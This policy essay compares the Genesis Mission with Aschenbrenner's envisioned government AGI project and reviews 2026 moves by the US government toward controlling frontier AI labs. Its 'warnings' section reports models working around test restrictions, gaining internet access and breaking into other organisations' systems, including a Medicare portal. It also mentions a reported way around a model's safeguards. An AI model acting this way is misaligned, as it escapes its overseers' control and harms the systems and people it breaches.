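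| | The Project, as Aschenbrenner imagined it | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| People | Extreme vetting and constant monitoring of the core researchers, with less freedom to leave | Vetting of people who use the Platform |
| Workplace | A SCIF or another secure site | National laboratories, universities and companies across the country |
| Data centres | Government protection against sabotage and attack | Federal security standards for the Platform's own systems |
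| Model weights | Secret, with help from the intelligence agencies | Rules for government data and models; companies keep their own weights |
| Foreign partners | A close alliance of democracies, perhaps under a secret pact | The science adviser looks for chances to collaborate on research |

Genesis needs to be fairly open, because its projects involve 369 institutions and a platform for science is of little use if most scientists can't use it. CSIS warned that models trained on sensitive federal data could reveal knowledge with military uses, and criticized the order for offering no framework for balancing secrecy and openness. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that the order did not specify who would get access, or whether the Platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security. The department has since leaned towards openness, at least for its unclassified work, by letting in universities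 and starting an initiative to build open-weight models.

Even perfect security on the Platform would not protect the frontier labs' weights. When a scientist sends a question to a frontier model through the Platform, the department can check who the scientist is, encrypt the question and control which data goes with it. It could also run a copy of the model on a secure government computer. But the company still has the original, along with copies for its other customers and the unreleased models it is training. A spy who wanted the weights would attack the company, where the department's vetting and monitoring don't apply.

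Aschenbrenner also worried that China would steal the labs' algorithmic discoveries, which make better models possible. Many of those discoveries are in the heads and messages of the labs' employees. Genesis vets people who use the government's system, but an OpenAI researcher who never uses it could keep working exactly as before. Aschenbrenner thought espionage was the only reason sufficient by itself for a government project, so security is probably the most important difference between The Project and Genesis after their aims.

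### Does the Manhattan Project comparison fit?

Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Beijing think tank with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security, thinks the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because it put enormous resources into a few specific physics and engineering problems, in secret, to produce one breakthrough. AI for science, in Li's view, has no single endpoint. It improves through repeated work on data, algorithms and computing, and most of its value comes from being used in many industries.

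Li also argues that no country can now monopolise a technology, because knowledge, people and capital move too freely. China advanced its algorithms despite American restrictions on advanced chips, which suggests to Li that adding computing power is not enough. In Li's view, relying on a central national platform means underestimating how widely innovation is distributed. Li concludes that the Manhattan Project label is "little more than a political rallying point".

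Much of this describes Genesis accurately. The mission has 33 challenges and no single goal equivalent to the atomic bomb, and its dozens of partners have their own goals. Li also expected cuts to federal research to make long-term funding uncertain, and the past year's budget fights support that prediction. But Li exaggerates in describing the Platform as an attempt to control the whole course of AI discovery. The order leaves the labs free to do their own research, and the department plans to give some of its models away.

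The argument works less well against The Project, because Aschenbrenner thinks AI does have a single decisive breakthrough, the automation of AI research. If he is right, concentrating chips and researchers in one secret effort could make sense for the same reasons a concentrated effort did in 1942. Li assumes AI will remain a general technology that spreads gradually, which is the point in dispute.

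A defender of the mission could reply to Li that the Department of Energy is unusually well suited to run a Manhattan Project. The department descends from the original and has laboratories that design nuclear weapons, computers for classified work, guarded sites and thousands of people with security clearances. Its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, received $25.4 billion for 2026, more than 50 times the Senate's ceiling for Genesis. Some of the mission's work is also military. In July the White House added a challenge to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. It also added challenges on materials for the nuclear arsenal and on tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source.

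The Department of Energy already has much of what Aschenbrenner thought private companies lacked, and it would be an obvious place to put a secret AI project. That is a good reason to think the comparison is more than rhetoric. But so far the department is using AI to help make weapons, such as by improving large metal castings, whereas Aschenbrenner expected AI itself to be the decisive weapon. The department also uses its classified facilities to protect its own secrets, which don't include the frontier labs' model weights.

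CSIS contrasts Genesis with the period after the Second World War, when the government could draw on wartime urgency and build new scientific institutions. Genesis has to persuade existing agencies, laboratories and universities to work together in peacetime, without emergency powers. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI to create that urgency.

Early in his chapter on The Project, Aschenbrenner dismisses several proposals for governing AI, including "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics". He calls them well-intentioned but thinks they make a "category error" by treating superintelligence as ordinary technology policy when it will be a matter of national survival. Genesis looks a lot like that cloud. It gives researchers, many of them academics, shared access to computers and models, and the $467.8 million is in the range he describes.

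Genesis only partly resembles the academic cloud, because it also has robotic laboratories, government data that no university could collect, and weapons work that no academic cloud would include. More importantly, Aschenbrenner was criticising the cloud as a response to superintelligence, while the administration presents Genesis as a way to do more science. A programme for designing better reactors and crops doesn't need to guard the AI labs' model weights. It also shouldn't be counted as the government's answer to superintelligence just because its founding order mentions the Manhattan Project.

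## Could the Genesis Mission still become such a project, or is one forming elsewhere in government?

Genesis could become The Project only if it gained a new aim, legal power over the frontier labs, far more money and custody of the labs' model weights. Outside Genesis, the government has gone further by pressuring the labs directly. During 2026 officials threatened to make Anthropic supply its technology on their terms, forced it to withdraw two models, and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. But the companies still decide what to build, so this isn't yet the project Aschenbrenner described.

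### Genesis as a first stage

The best argument for seeing Genesis as an early stage of The Project is that the atomic bomb project also started slowly, and Aschenbrenner expects the government to repeat that pattern. In *Situational Awareness* he recalls that Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, in a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. The government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which at first did little beyond giving Enrico Fermi $6,000. In 1941 the committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the project by at least a year.

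The full effort therefore started about 26 months after the committee did. If Genesis took as long, its full effort would start in January 2028, well inside Aschenbrenner's window. Officials and AI companies have also begun working together through the mission. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, met the officials in charge within a month of the order. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an assessment of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, Philipp Dubach says he thinks Genesis "could harden into Manhattan-Project-style consolidation" by 2028, but he doesn't explain how.

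The analogy is imperfect because the Uranium Committee studied the bomb itself, while Genesis pays for research on reactors, crops and power grids. Fermi wanted to know whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and a positive answer led to larger experiments of the same kind and eventually to a weapon. If one of Genesis's fusion projects succeeds, the obvious next step is a fusion plant, and officials will have learned little about whether superintelligence is near.

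A closer counterpart to the committee is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Its tests could convince officials that superintelligence is coming, much as early experiments convinced officials about the atomic bomb. OpenAI and Anthropic take part voluntarily. The department announced in 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would join them, then took the announcement down, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The comparison is still imperfect, because the government can now wait for the labs to build the technology. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1939, so the government had to start a project or go without a bomb.

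To turn Genesis into The Project, officials would first need authority over the labs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might supply it. The act gives government orders priority and lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials. A president could send the available AI chips to a single project, which would make large training runs impossible anywhere else, even though the labs would remain private. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this use of the law is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

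The project would also need computing power, which the government could get by spending on the scale of the original Manhattan Project or by taking over the labs' data centres. It would have to hold the labs' weights, including those of unreleased models, on systems it guarded itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure such an effort, concluded that it "wouldn't be easy". The study drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and people who had run cyber campaigns for governments.

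After all these changes, little of Genesis would be left except its computers, laboratories and security-cleared staff. A president who wanted The Project might well put it in the Department of Energy, but would probably write a new order instead of adapting the Genesis one. Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the mission.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government could also build The Project by taking control of the private labs. Its first open conflict with one of them came in early 2026, over Anthropic's model Claude, which officials already used in classified work. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Fortune's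 AI editor thought this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

Instead of carrying out the threat, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and offered OpenAI a contract. The label is hard to reconcile with the threat, because an order under the act would have forced Anthropic to join the defence effort, whereas the label marks it as a supplier to avoid. A government that wanted to merge the leading labs would be unlikely to start by excluding one of them.

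Hegseth's threat comes close to meeting the state-control test in one respect, because he claimed the final say over how the military could use a frontier model. The Cairo Review treats this kind of dispute as a likely route to nationalisation, because a military that depends on a model won't want its supplier to have a veto. But Hegseth was trying to control the use of a finished model, not what Anthropic trained next.

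The dispute also showed why recruiting the core team for The Project could be difficult. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. Some of them might also refuse to move to a secure site.

### Control over releases

In June the administration began to intervene in who could use new models. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, points out that it was voluntary on paper. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

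One of them was Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. Officials believed they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards but gave no details, according to The Cairo Review. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. If so, it was the opposite of Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies, because it also excluded British and Japanese users.

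Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August and kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). By October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

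The legal basis for compulsory licensing looks weak. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would block it unless the administration relied on an existing statute or got a new one from Congress. The companies have complied anyway. They need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign sales, so they have good reasons not to sue.

These restrictions are the closest the government has come to passing the state-control test. Officials decided, at least for a few weeks, who could use some of the most advanced models, which is half of what the test requires, but they did not direct the work that produced those models. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar power over medicines without running the drug companies. The restrictions also involve no merger, no trillions in spending and no secure site.

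They also don't address Aschenbrenner's fear that a chief executive could use a superintelligence to seize power. If a government blocks the release of such a model, the company still has it, so the chief executive can still use it and a thief can still steal it.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the government's new name for ordinary AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed on four layers of control:

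- monitoring of models during training and use, including checks that they don't break into other systems;
- an internal team to confirm that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

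The accord looks a little like what Aschenbrenner expected. He thought the labs would join a national effort "voluntarily", as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. But the accord is much closer to those commitments than to a merger, since the companies promised audits and remained competitors. It meets none of his tests, and it gives the state less control than the June restrictions did because auditors and company directors do the checking.

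### The NSA's request

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

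The NSA only made a request, but that request resembles The Project more than the accord does. The agency wanted a say in research itself, and a small team working with an intelligence agency on secret results is roughly what Aschenbrenner imagined for AGI. If the companies agreed and the team moved somewhere guarded, the arrangement would partly meet his test of a core team at a secure site. Even then, it would cover only cryptography, and the labs could still train their next models as they liked.

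Similarly, Szilard pleaded for secrecy about atomic research before most scientists believed in the bomb, and they ignored him. Secrecy may be harder now. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

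### The warnings came, but the response was different

Aschenbrenner expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" to push Washington into action, and one of his examples was AI hacking critical systems on its own. Something close to this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. During testing, the model had worked around its restrictions, gained broad internet access and sent a researcher an unexpected email. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents, and one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal.

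Basu calls this the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and describes the accord as Washington's response to it. That counts against Aschenbrenner's account of how The Project would begin, because a warning of roughly the kind he described came roughly when he expected, and the president asked the companies to police themselves.

Aschenbrenner could reply that these warnings were too mild. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, and officials also dismissed Covid until it was very close. An AI attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid might change minds much faster. This reply is reasonable, but if he could give it after every weak response, no weak response could count against his forecast before its deadline.

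Aschenbrenner also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might trigger a government project. The Cairo Review says Chinese actors may have gained some access to Mythos before the June restrictions, but that this is unlikely to have been the main reason for the restrictions. A public spying scandal at a frontier lab would test his theory better than the hacking incidents, because it would bear directly on his strongest reason for a government project.

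In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Aschenbrenner doesn't anticipate such a response in his chapter on The Project, where he expected officials who took superintelligence seriously to race to build it, and to restrict it mainly in other countries. The bill has not become law, but it shows that fear of superintelligence can lead politicians to try to ban it rather than start a Manhattan Project. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, by contrast, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

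### Nationalisation by degrees

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits the events of 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast. It predicted that the government would take control of frontier AI gradually as security worries grew. It called a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" because the AI industry, unlike nuclear research, has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants.

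The Cairo Review describes how such a process might unfold, with officials first requiring information about models, then gaining a say over their release, and then bringing the labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. They would consider an outright takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. The United States has already taken much of the second step and parts of the third, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government could go further if China made a breakthrough, if officials learned about a training run too late, or if the military couldn't operate without the labs' models.

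The Cairo Review considers the most likely outcome to be a group of private companies with security clearances, secret government work and a duty to put the state first in a crisis. This is quite close to Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The remaining difference is that under soft nationalisation the labs could set their own goals and go on building AI mainly for their customers, whereas under The Project the government would make superintelligence a national defence programme.

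Cost is one reason to expect gradual control. The Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners of property it takes, as Wong and Shroff note in the Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI*. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. Buying both at those prices would cost at least $3.4 trillion, so Congress would have to appropriate trillions, as Aschenbrenner predicted, before buying any more chips. A minority stake would be cheaper but wouldn't give the government control of a company. In June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the labs, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

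OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Schneier and Sanders (2026) object that the labs have put investors ahead of the public, and argue for a conditional takeover in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A government that followed their advice might acquire the leading labs through something like a bailout, without having decided to race for superintelligence.

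The economist Tyler Cowen opposes nationalisation because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software, according to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). Such opposition is a practical problem for Aschenbrenner because the people most eager to beat China may also be the most reluctant to disrupt the labs. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a lead over China is of little use if China can steal the models' weights.

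### How others have graded the forecast

In the spring of 2026, after Hegseth's threat, Wong and Shroff wrote that Aschenbrenner "may have been prescient". The threat supports his view that the government would be interested in controlling AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the government will build superintelligence itself.

Dubach is more critical in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Using evidence up to 21 May, he found no merger of the labs, no trillions in funding from Congress and no coalition of democracies. He also noted that the government had loosened export controls on chips, when Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten them. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner predicted computing and energy well because those trends are fairly regular, but predicted politics badly because elections and changes of leadership are not. He gives Aschenbrenner partial credit for the growth of defence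 contracts with AI companies, and calls his own verdict provisional.

The June restrictions came after his cut-off date. They strengthen the case that the state is gaining control of frontier AI, but they don't change his findings on the merger, the money or the coalition. A scorecard published two years after Aschenbrenner's essays graded the prediction of a government AGI project "open". Its author saw growing involvement by the security services but no Project, and noted that the deadline hadn't passed.
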